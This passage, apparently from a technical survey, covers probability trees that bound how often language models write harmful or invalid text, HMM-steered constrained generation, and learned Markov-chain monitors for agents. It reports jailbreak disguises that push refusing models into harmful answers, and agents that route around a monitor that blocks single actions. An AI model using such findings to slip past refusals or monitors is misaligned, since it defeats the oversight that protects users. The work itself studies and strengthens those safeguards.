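With k = 3 and L = 10, a tree that follows three tokens at every step has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^10 = 88,573 text states. Building it takes 29,524 runs of the network, one for each text shorter than ten tokens. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 10^47 ten-token continuations possible with a vocabulary of 50,000. But at 20 tokens, about a sentence, the tree has 5.2 billion text states.

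For Mistral, the tree of five-token continuations took 6.4 hours to build and another seven to check. The checking time is avoidable because texts only get longer, so the tree has no loops and a program can add up the probabilities in a single pass from the longest texts back to the prompt. The building time is harder to reduce because it comes from running the network.

A short tree can also lose most of the probability. If each step keeps exactly 90% of it, about 35% (0.9^10) remains after ten steps, and the other 65% is in the rest states. Keeping 90% after ten steps would require keeping about 99% at each step.

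The lost probability limits what the tree can prove. Write b for the probability of a bad text in the tree, u for the total probability in the rest states, and p for the true probability that the language model writes a bad text within L tokens. Then

b ≤ p ≤ b + u

The lower bound holds because LLMCHECKER doesn't rescale any probabilities, so every text in the tree has the same probability as in the language model. The upper bound holds because every other text leaves the tree at exactly one point and, at worst, all of these texts are bad. With u = 0.65 and b = 0.02, the true probability is between 0.02 and 0.67. Rescaling the tree so that its probabilities sum to one would give 0.02 / 0.35 ≈ 0.057, which looks more precise, but the true probability could be higher or lower.

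If an engineer treats every rest state as possibly bad, the tree is a sound abstraction for this prompt and this length. But u must then be small for the tree to show that a bad text is unlikely. To prove a risk below 1% over ten tokens, the tree would have to keep at least 99.9% of the probability at every step, even if it contained no bad text.

Gross and colleagues report b but not u. They describe their results as exact, which is true of the truncated process but not of the language model. With α = 0.8 and L = 5, the tree may keep as little as 0.8^5, or 33%, of the probability, and even less where k cuts a step short. The table therefore does not establish that Mistral is more likely than Llama 2 to write male-leaning text. High lower bounds are still useful. For example, Gemma-7B's result means that at least a third of its continuations closely match the novel after five tokens.

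Increasing k did not solve the problem. For Gemma-2B with L = 2 and α = 0.9, increasing k from 9 to 32,000 raised the result only from 0.004 to 0.005, while the building time rose from 29 to 637 seconds. The larger tree had 9,637 states, so no step can have reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, and the tree must have kept at least 0.9², or 81%, of the probability. This gives an upper bound of about 0.195, roughly 40 times the lower bound of 0.005. A stable value of b is poor evidence that the tree contains most of the bad texts, since both trees leave out the unlikely ones.

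The finite model stays small when the network only has to choose an action in a small environment. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) tests language models on crossing an icy four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. The researchers ran the network once for each square it could reach and combined its answers with the known chance of slipping. A model checker then computed the exact probability of success. This works because the prompt contains only the current square and a fixed random seed makes the network give the same answer to the same prompt. An agent that remembers earlier steps or samples its answers freely needs a larger finite model.

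### Manufacturing plans and molecules

A tree can also describe a smaller, specialised network. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) proves the truncation bound and applies it to a small GPT-2 network with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The network reads six features of a metal part and writes a sequence of manufacturing operations. Only 7,840 different parts are possible.

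Spieker and colleagues' method follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It stops following a text once the text's total probability falls below 0.01% or its length reaches 20 tokens. The property is that each plan starts with exactly one operation that shapes the part, then removes material if necessary, and finishes the surface last. They checked eight versions of the network, trained on 1% to 70% of the parts, and built 37,554 chains, one for each combination of version and test part.

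They summarise the results in a coverage curve. For each probability θ, the curve gives the share of inputs for which the property holds with probability at least θ. The last column of the table gives the curve's value at θ = 0.9.

| Parts used in training | Plans correct in testing | Average probability of complete plans in the tree | Parts certified at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.0% |
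| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.922 | 70.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

Test accuracy reaches 100% at 15% training, but it depends only on the plan the network writes when it always picks the most likely token. If the network samples its tokens, it will sometimes write other plans. At 15% training, complete plans in the tree account for 90.7% of the probability on average, so up to 9.3% belongs to texts that the method stopped following.

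These texts may be valid. Spieker and colleagues describe the probability that remains in the best network, even with much lower cut-offs, as spread over valid alternative plans. But the method never completed those texts, so they could also be misordered or malformed. In the trees, misordered plans appear only in networks trained on less than 10% of the parts. The most likely one has a probability of 0.0035 and starts with grinding, a finishing operation, before anything has shaped the part. Test accuracy can't rule out misordered plans from the fully accurate networks, but the evidence includes no actual case.

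The coverage curve is conservative in the same way, because it counts a part only if the lower bound reaches θ. The network with 15% training fails this measure on 42% of parts, but those parts may all have well-ordered plans. As training increases, the network concentrates its probability and the bounds tighten. The curve also depends on the sampling settings. For the networks with 30% and 70% training, coverage was at least 97% up to a temperature of 1, which leaves the network's distribution unmodified, but fell sharply at 1.3, where unlikely tokens become more common.

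Expanding the most probable discarded branches can narrow the bounds, but only slowly. Five rounds of expansion lowered the median lost probability from 0.048 to 0.035 for the network with 30% training, and from 0.929 to 0.919 for the one with 1%.

A second network in the same study, with 87 million parameters, does generate invalid outputs. It writes molecules in SMILES, which represents each molecule as a string of characters. A chemistry program checked whether each complete string described a possible molecule. For 181 of 200 prompts, the tree contained at least one invalid complete string, and for 110 it contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, complete strings had an average probability of 0.248, and valid molecules accounted for 0.084 of that. The network therefore generated an invalid string with an average probability of at least 0.164 on those 90 prompts. Although the trees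 leave out most of the probability, this lower bound is enough to prove that the fault exists.

### Harmful text behind a refusal

The same kind of tree can measure how close a language model is to giving a harmful answer when it appears to refuse. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful reachability as the total probability of the continuations that a judge, here another language model, classifies as harmful. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues used LLMCHECKER's construction with α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, but they added the probabilities directly instead of using an external model checker, and ran the network on all texts of the same length together.

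They tested four language models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every request when they always picked the most likely token. The table shows how much probability the tree still gave to harmful answers, first for the plain requests and then for the worst of 18 standard disguises. The last column gives the share of requests for which sampling produced a harmful answer under at least one disguise.

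| Language model | Harmful probability, plain request | Harmful probability, worst disguise | Requests with a harmful sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |

A test based on the most likely answer gives all four models the same perfect score, although Mistral's harmful probability was about 100 times Llama's. The tree's harmful probability also matched actual behaviour fairly well. For 540 combinations of request and disguise, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 answers from each model and had a different classifier judge them. The rank correlation between the harmful probability and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.73.

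The low values don't prove that a model is safe. With k = 2 and L = 8, the tree has at most 256 complete continuations. If the two most likely tokens always covered 99% of the probability, these continuations would cover at least 92% of it, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee fails whenever two tokens don't cover enough of the probability. If the two tokens covered 80% at each step, the continuations would cover only 17%. The judge also classifies each answer from only its first eight tokens, or about half a dozen words.

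### Following the likeliest texts first

LLMCHECKER uses as much computation on unlikely texts as on likely ones. If the three tokens it follows at each step always have probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.05, then after ten steps the most likely text has a probability of 0.028 and the least likely about 10^−13.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier of the same name that always extends the most probable unfinished text. An automatic check classifies each finished response as acceptable or unacceptable. The total probability of the acceptable responses found so far is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable response, and one minus the total probability of the unacceptable ones is an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text at a time can resolve every text above a given probability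 in fewer runs of the network.

BEAVER was tested on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and responses of up to 32 tokens. Each prompt took about two minutes. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response were 0.68 and 0.91 for Qwen3-4B, and 0.02 and 0.24 for Llama-3.3-70B. These bounds distinguish the two models, but the gap between the lower and upper bounds was at least 0.2 for every model.

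Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if the chance of an acceptable response was at least 0.9, a lenient standard that allows up to one bad response in ten. Even so, in a test of insecure code, the bounds left between 120 and 161 prompts, depending on the model, undecided out of 300.

In their comparison, BEAVER certified risk in up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did. That verifier also adds up the probabilities of individual responses, so it gains nothing from drawing the same response twice, whereas an ordinary statistical estimate uses every sample. If 1,000 independent responses contain no violation, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, however long the responses are. For long texts, this upper bound is far tighter than a tree can give, but it has a small chance of being wrong, and the sampling is unlikely to reveal a very rare failure.

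*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Sampling gives an upper bound at a stated confidence, and a partial tree gives a lower bound that holds with certainty. To find rare harmful texts, the method computes the average difference between the activations of harmful and harmless responses and extends the texts whose activations point in the harmful direction. If this direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful texts, but the lower bound still holds because it counts only texts that the search has found and the safety check has rejected.

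For one prompt to Llama 3.2-3B, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens, sampling found no harmful response and gave an upper bound of 0.052 on the probability of one. The tree gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10^−7, which proves that a harmful response is possible. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which are five orders of magnitude apart.

All of these trees are checks to run before deployment. Each describes one prompt, so a live system would have to build a new tree for every request, and even BEAVER's two minutes is too long to wait for 32 tokens. Spieker and colleagues also intend their method for choosing a network and its settings before release. However, a live system can sometimes apply the rule used in such a check. Checking a finished plan against the ordering rule from Spieker and colleagues takes little computation, so a system can draw several plans and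 keep one that passes. They calculate that with ten draws at a temperature of 0.5, even the network with 1% training would produce a correctly ordered plan for almost every part.

### Steering generation with a hidden Markov model

A finite model can run during generation if it groups texts together instead of giving each its own state. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, a method that uses a hidden Markov model (HMM) for this. An HMM is a Markov chain whose states are not directly visible. Each state has a probability for every token it might emit and for every state that might come next.

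Zhang and colleagues fit the HMM by distillation, training it to imitate the language model's output. They sampled five million texts from TULU2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and used them to train an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about two billion parameters. They train the HMM only once, because it does not depend on the rule to be enforced. *Norm-Q* (2025), a study of how to compress these HMMs, describes a smaller one with 4,096 states and 223 million parameters, fitted to 200,000 sentences from GPT-2 Large.

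The rule itself takes the form of a DFA over tokens. At each step, Ctrl-G needs the probability that the finished text will be accepted. It computes this backwards from the end. Write w(t, z, s) for the chance of acceptance after t tokens, when the HMM is in state z and the DFA in state s. At the maximum length, w is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Before that,

w(t, z, s) = Σ over z′ of P(z′ | z) × Σ over x of P(x | z′) × w(t + 1, z′, δ(s, x))

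where z′ is the next hidden state, x the next token, and δ(s, x) the state to which that token moves the DFA. All texts that lead to the same pair of states share one value of w. The work therefore grows in proportion to the maximum length, whereas the tree grows exponentially. It also grows with the number of transitions in the DFA and with the square of the number of hidden states.

To choose a token, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability by the HMM's estimate of the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule, such as a requirement that the reply contain the word "allergy". It then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

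| Next token | Language model | Chance of acceptance | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| "Before" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| end of text | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The HMM only approximates the language model, so the values 0.1 and 0.5 may be wrong. If they were 0.2 and 0.4, the first two tokens would each have a probability of 0.5. The third would still have a probability of zero, because ending the reply now leaves no continuation that the DFA accepts, and a sum over no texts is zero whatever the HMM's parameters are. The DFA alone therefore excludes every token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy. Errors in the HMM affect the choice among the remaining tokens and can make the text less natural. In the worst case, the HMM could wrongly give zero probability to every valid continuation, and generation would stop without breaking the rule.

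In tests of story writing with required phrases, length limits or both, Ctrl-G on TULU2-7B satisfied the constraints every time. GPT-4, prompted with the same constraints, satisfied them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human judges rated Ctrl-G's continuations slightly lower than GPT-4's, at 4.08 against 4.40 out of 5, but its insertions slightly higher. Ctrl-G's extra computation per token stays constant as the text gets longer, while the language model's computation grows, so the relative overhead shrinks.

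A monitor could also use the same probability to warn that a rule is likely to be broken. But the guarantee comes from blocking tokens, so it would not cover these warnings, which would depend on the HMM's accuracy.

It also covers only what a DFA can express, such as required words, banned phrases and formats. A model can write something harmful without using any banned words. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses an HMM to steer towards broader qualities such as safety, and *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) combines an HMM with a neural network that encodes the text so far, partly to reduce toxicity. No exact rule supplies the zeros for such qualities, so the steering depends on estimates.

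Rules about an agent's actions are easier to make exact, but they can require enormous automata. A household robot's plan must have a valid format, and each action must be possible in the current situation. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single DFA for both requirements in a typical task would have 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory. Their version of Ctrl-G uses one automaton for the format of tokens and another for the order of whole actions, such as opening the dishwasher before putting a plate in it. This reduces the memory to 1.6 gigabytes without weakening the rule.

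On 100 household tasks, Llama 3.1-8B wrote an executable plan only 1% of the time, and enforcing the format alone did not change this. With both automata, every plan was executable, but only 47% achieved the goal. On the Embodied Agent Interface benchmark, 97.7% of a similar model's plans were executable in the VirtualHome simulator and 89% in the BEHAVIOR simulator. The guarantee covers only the rules in the automata, so the remaining failures do not contradict it. Those rules may have differed from the simulators' rules, and the method enforces only the format for tasks it classifies as impossible.

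## Predicting an agent's violations with a learned Markov chain

Ctrl-G and Meta-Ctrl enforce rules while a language model writes a complete plan. Many agents instead choose one action at a time, observing each result before choosing the next, so a monitor has to judge each action as the agent chooses it. The simplest monitor compares the next action with a list of rules. A more sophisticated one estimates how the run is likely to continue and intervenes several steps before a likely violation.

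### Rules for the next action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, predicates to check, and a response. One rule for a household robot applies whenever the agent is about to pour something. It checks whether the target is on a list of objects that may get wet and, if not, stops the agent. The robot can therefore water a houseplant but can't pour water over a laptop. A rule can also respond by asking the user, having the language model reconsider, or carrying out a fixed action. Checking the predicates takes one to three milliseconds.

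Wang and colleagues tested the rules on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, some of them hazardous. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The pouring rule alone prevented 96 hazardous cases. Hand-written rules also kept a simulated car within the law in all eight driving scenarios. A few rules can therefore cover many known hazards, but the researchers developed them from detailed descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the tests don't establish whether the rules would cover a new hazard.

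The rules were less precise on code. A coding agent given risky instructions tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The paper's figure of over 90% matches these counts only if we exclude 58 programs in which the agent had not produced the intended flaw.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. On household tasks, 95.56% of the alarms from these rules were correct, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. One rule banned pouring altogether, and another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Language models also make mistakes in other translations into formal languages. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

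Some hazards arise from a series of individually harmless actions. For example, an agent may light the stove, go to the living room and stay there. An expert could write a rule against leaving the kitchen with the stove on, but that rule would also stop an agent that was only leaving to fetch the salt. The decision to intervene therefore depends on what the agent usually does next.

### From recorded runs to a chain

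*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) predicts an agent's violations with a Markov chain learned from recorded runs. Wang and Sun renamed the method ProbGuard in their 2026 revision of the paper, which is the source of the results below.

In the stove example, the agent must never stay out of the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. An expert writes this rule, and the facts in it become the predicates: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Three predicates give at most eight abstract states. The unsafe state is the one where the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and the time limit has passed.

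The agent then attempts tasks in a simulator. After each step, a program evaluates the predicates and records the abstract state. If the agent lights the stove, leaves briefly, returns and turns it off, the program records the sequence Off, Cooking, Unattended, Cooking, Off.

ProbGuard counts how often each state follows each state, including itself. Suppose the runs visit Cooking 20 times, and the next state is Cooking again 12 times, Off 8 times and Unattended never. Plain counting would give the step to Unattended a probability of zero, and the monitor would treat it as impossible. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every physically possible step, which is called Laplace smoothing. The three probabilities become 13/23, 9/23 and 1/23, or about 0.57, 0.39 and 0.04. The step from Cooking directly to the unsafe state stays at zero, because the agent must first spend time outside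 the kitchen. An expert has to specify which steps are possible.

Smoothing can also assign risk to transitions that never occurred in the runs. If the runs visit a state only twice and four different states could follow it, each successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/6. If one of those is the unsafe state, the monitor estimates about a 17% chance of entering it on the next step.

A model checker then computes the probability of staying safe from each state, as for the four-state chain at the beginning. When these probabilities are stored in advance, a runtime check takes 5 to 28 milliseconds for chains of up to 16 states, compared with about 430 milliseconds when they are computed afresh.

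The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, θ. In the stove example, θ is 0.9. When the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the probability is 0.86, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the language model's prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the risky transition with its probability. The agent can then turn off the stove before it leaves, but the warning doesn't force it to. The monitor can instead halt the run.

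In the 2025 version, Wang and Sun give an example with a metal fork and a microwave. The learned risk of the fork ending up in a running microwave was 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork was inside. With a permitted risk of 0.05, the monitor would intervene as soon as the fork went in, two steps before the unsafe state.

### Household tasks

The household experiment also used SafeAgentBench. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Wang and Sun learned a chain for each task from 30 runs. The table's last two columns compare each row with the unmonitored results.

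| Response and threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

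At the strictest threshold, halting prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it stopped about 87% of runs before they either became unsafe or were completed. More than half of those runs would probably have succeeded without halting, since the completion rate fell by 49 percentage points and the unsafe rate by 38.

The chain therefore separated good runs from bad ones rather poorly. If the halted runs would otherwise have ended in the same proportions as the unmonitored ones, the four halting rows give an AUROC of only about 0.63. Smoothing may be part of the cause, because many states get few visits in 30 runs. The predicates may also be too coarse to distinguish an agent that is about to cause harm from one that is not.

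Warning the agent worked much better than halting it. Warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65% and completed runs by 20%, while halting reduced unsafe runs by 28% for a similar loss of completed tasks. A false alarm does less damage when the agent can read the warning, reconsider and carry on. But the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from predicting violations and how much from reminding the agent of the safety rule. Wang and Sun did not compare the warnings with a fixed note about the rule in every prompt, which would not need a Markov chain.

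Blocking individual actions does not easily avoid the drawbacks of halting an agent. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with tools, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study.

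Wang and Sun argue that ProbGuard needs less manual work than AgentSpec, and they found that it used 12% fewer tokens because it ends risky runs earlier. They do not give unsafe or completion rates for AgentSpec on the same tasks, so we can't tell from their experiment which is safer. The two papers' figures are also not directly comparable, because AgentSpec's tests counted hazardous and safe tasks separately. ProbGuard also needs some programming for each new domain, about 200 lines of code for the household tasks.

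### Driving

The second experiment used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. This experiment tests the prediction method but provides no evidence about language-model agents, because Apollo is not a language model. ProbGuard can monitor Apollo because the predicates describe only the situation on the road, such as the car's speed, the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

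Many traffic rules contain a deadline. One requires the car to start within ten seconds once the light is green and the road is clear. A predicate about the present moment cannot express this, so ProbGuard adds a small automaton that counts down from 100, one step every tenth of a second. The automaton returns to its idle state if the car moves in time; otherwise it enters a violation state and stays there. Wang and Sun combine this automaton with the Markov chain, so that each combined state records both the traffic situation and the time left. Breaking the deadline then means reaching an unsafe state, as in the stove example.

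They tested seven scenarios in which the car broke a rule, again learning each chain from 30 runs. The table gives the average time in seconds between the first alarm and the violation.

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, second | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
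| Collision, first | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Safe runs with a false alarm** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

Only the monitor in the first column is usable. At θ = 0.7, the monitor raised an alarm in every safe run, so an alarm gave no information about whether a violation was coming. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, which the abstract of the 2025 version highlights, was also recorded at θ = 0.7.

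At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms. It gave more than six seconds' warning in four of the seven scenarios and less than a second in the other three. Each check takes about a tenth of a second, and Wang and Sun suggest running one every half-second to a second, so warnings of 0.01 and 0.34 seconds would come too late to be useful. They count all seven scenarios as detected because each alarm came before the violation.

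The first collision scenario, a left turn, shows why a lenient threshold can delay the alarm. For a slow-moving car, the chain gave a collision risk of 47% with no priority traffic ahead and 57% when another vehicle had priority. A monitor with θ = 0.3 raises an alarm only when the risk exceeds 70%, so it raises none in either case. With θ = 0.5, it raises an alarm in the second case.

Wang and Sun also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. With REDriver at its most sensitive setting and ProbGuard at θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, REDriver warned earlier in three, and they warned equally early in the other two. Wang and Sun do not report REDriver's false alarms, so it's unclear which monitor better balances early warnings against false alarms.

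### How many runs an estimate needs

The paper discusses two PAC guarantees for learned chains, each allowing an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, and 30 runs are too few for either.

The weaker guarantee applies to a chain with plain counts and to one property chosen in advance, such as avoiding a collision. In the driving domain, it requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 for this margin. With plain counts, the chain's probability of reaching the unsafe state from the start of a run equals the share of recorded runs that reached it, so a simple tally would give the same estimate. The proof covers only this starting estimate, but a monitor has to make decisions in the middle of a run, in states that fewer of the recorded runs may have visited.

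With 30 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.25, so if the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1. Even if all 30 runs were safe, they would show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 9.5%, which is barely enough for a threshold of 0.9.

The stronger guarantee covers a whole class of properties at once and applies to the smoothed chain. It requires enough visits to every state, because small errors in individual transition probabilities can produce much larger errors in the results computed from them. Suppose a car stays in its present state with probability 0.9999 at each step, and otherwise either completes its journey or collides, with probability 0.00005 each. The probability of an eventual collision is one half. If the learned chain underestimates the probability of colliding at each step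 by 0.00004, and overestimates the probability of staying by the same amount, the probability of an eventual collision falls to one sixth.

The number of visits required grows with the square of a factor that measures this amplification. For the household chains, the factor ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The household agent in AgentSpec's tests took about ten seconds per run. At that speed, the runs for a single task would take from an hour and a half to more than 11 days.

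For the driving chains, the factor was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and Sun could not obtain the stronger guarantee for these chains, so they used plain counts, which have the problem that smoothing was meant to solve.

Wang and Sun acknowledge the gap and present the 30-run experiments as a test of the monitor's usefulness, not as a certification. The PAC guarantee therefore applies only when their algorithm runs to completion, and none of the monitors they tested has it.

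### What the predicates leave out

Neither guarantee covers poorly chosen predicates, which can violate the Markov assumption. Wang and Sun name this as a primary threat to their results. In the stove example, an agent that has gone to fetch an ingredient and one that has forgotten the stove are both in the state Unattended, so the chain gives them the same risk, although the first will probably return in time. Engineers can test whether the next state in recorded runs depends on earlier states as well as the current one, but Wang and Sun report no such test.

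ProbGuard's own warnings can also break the assumption. The chain describes an agent that has received no warnings, but a warning is meant to change what the agent does next. An agent that has just read one may be much less likely to leave the stove on, yet the monitor assigns it the same risk until a predicate changes.

A simulator can report exactly whether the stove is on, but outside a simulator predicates can be wrong. For example, an office agent may depend on a detector that sometimes misses personal data in a document. Suppose a leak occurs only if two such detectors both fail, and each fails on 5% of documents. The risk is 0.25% if the failures are independent, but 5% if both detectors fail on the same documents.

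Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold for any correlation between the predicates. In this example, the sound bound is 5%. On benchmarks for agents that use a terminal or call tools, they report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods. The bound accounts for uncertain predicates, but not for relevant facts that the policy leaves out.

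### Learning while the agent runs

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it afterwards, so its estimates may become outdated if the language model or its surroundings change. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that keeps learning while the agent works.

AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which extends a Markov chain with actions. The agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A developer defines the states and actions by hand. Each tool call adds an observation, which a background program uses to update the probabilities. The program also runs a model checker periodically. If a result crosses a limit the developer set, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

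Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. Its states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, and its runs end in success or failure. In the learned model, the agent might search the code 75% of the time after forming a hypothesis and look for similar function calls the other 25%. AgentGuard can then estimate the chance of a successful fix and the number of steps still needed. A very high estimate of the remaining steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop and that stopping it would save money.

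The model checker's answer to the query for success is the maximum probability over all possible choices of action, so it is an optimistic estimate. Suppose searching the code leads to a fix with probability 0.4 and looking for similar calls does so with probability 0.8. The maximum is 0.8, but an agent that searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time succeeds with probability 0.5. For a safety rule, the maximum probability of a violation would be a cautious estimate, since it assumes the worst choice at every step.

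Online learning is better suited to common problems such as loops and wasted effort, which soon appear in the data, than to rare and serious violations. AgentGuard estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, so unless the developer adds smoothing, it can't predict a harmful step until the agent has taken it once.

Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and reports no measurements of prevented violations, false alarms or completed tasks. Rechecking the whole model after each update could become slow for complex agents, and Koohestani suggests that future versions recompute only the parts that have changed.

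## State machines built from agent logs

ProbGuard needs an expert to write its predicates, and AgentGuard needs a developer to define its states and actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) requires less manual work because it builds a state machine directly from an agent's logs, with one state for each kind of step. This takes about a tenth of a second at most. The paper uses the machine to predict an agent's next step and to detect runs that are likely to fail.

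### From messages to states

The method first converts each message in a log into an activity symbol. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise it is the type of command, or the sender's role and the type of content. SWE-agent, a coding agent, used 175 different commands, which Cho and colleagues grouped into seven categories such as search, edit and submit. Combining these categories with the type of message gave 24 symbols. Agents that mainly converse need a different rule. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats replies that differ only in wording as the same activity, so every request for confirmation gets the same symbol.

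Suppose a log contains one run: user, search, edit, search, execute. The algorithm builds a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning of a run. Here it has six nodes, from the empty start to the complete run. The tree allows only recorded runs and their beginnings, so it would reject most new runs. In SWE-agent's logs, 82% of runs have a sequence that no other run has.

The algorithm then merges all nodes reached by the same activity. Two nodes in the example end in "search", so they become one state.

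| State | Activities that can follow |
|---|---|
| Start | user |
| User | search |
| Search | edit, execute |
| Edit | search |
| Execute | none |

The merged machine contains a loop from Search to Edit and back, so it also allows the sequence user → search → execute and runs with any number of edits, although the log contains none of these.

Finally, the algorithm drops every transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only one leaving its state. If 100 runs followed the pattern above and one other run went straight from edit to execute, the machine would have no transition from edit to execute.

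Every node in the tree except the start has exactly one activity leading into it, so merging nodes by that activity leaves one state per activity plus the start state. The machine is deterministic because "search" always leads to Search. The idea is an old one from process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) defines a *directly-follows graph* as a graph with an arrow from one activity to another if the second can come directly after the first. An engineer could build the same machine without a tree by listing the adjacent pairs of activities in the log.

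Before the last step, the machine is a sound abstraction of the recorded activity sequences. Dropping the one-off transitions gives up even that.

The state also records only the last activity. Suppose an agent must log in before it reads customer records but can browse without logging in. If some recorded runs go "login, browse, read" and others begin with "browse", the machine also allows "browse, read", which breaks the rule. L* would give "login, browse" and "browse" separate states once it found a suffix that distinguished them.

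### Learning from positive examples only

An agent's logs contain only positive examples, meaning runs the agent produced, so they don't show what the agent cannot do. Even a failed run is a positive example, because the agent produced it. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no algorithm can identify every regular language from positive examples alone.

Suppose the logs contain runs in which a coding agent retries a failing test once, twice and three times. The software may limit the agent to three retries or set no limit. If the learner guesses that there is no limit, no recorded run will ever contradict it, even if a limit exists. If the learner always guesses that the limit is the most retries seen so far, it will never reach the right answer if there is no limit. Any rule for switching between the two guesses fails for some agent and some order of examples. L* avoids the problem because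 it can choose a string and test it on the network.

Cho and colleagues therefore aim only to recover the complete table of adjacent pairs, not to identify the process that generates the agent's behaviour. Positive examples are enough for this because there are finitely many pairs and each will eventually appear. Their machines are close to *k-testable* languages, which are defined by the short pieces of text they allow. Linard, de la Higuera and Vaandrager (2018) study these languages in *Learning Unions of k-Testable Languages*.

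How many runs does this take? Suppose the complete table has r transitions and each appears in a random run with probability at least p. The chance that N independent runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−pN). The chance of missing any of the r transitions is therefore at most r × e^(−pN). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ gives

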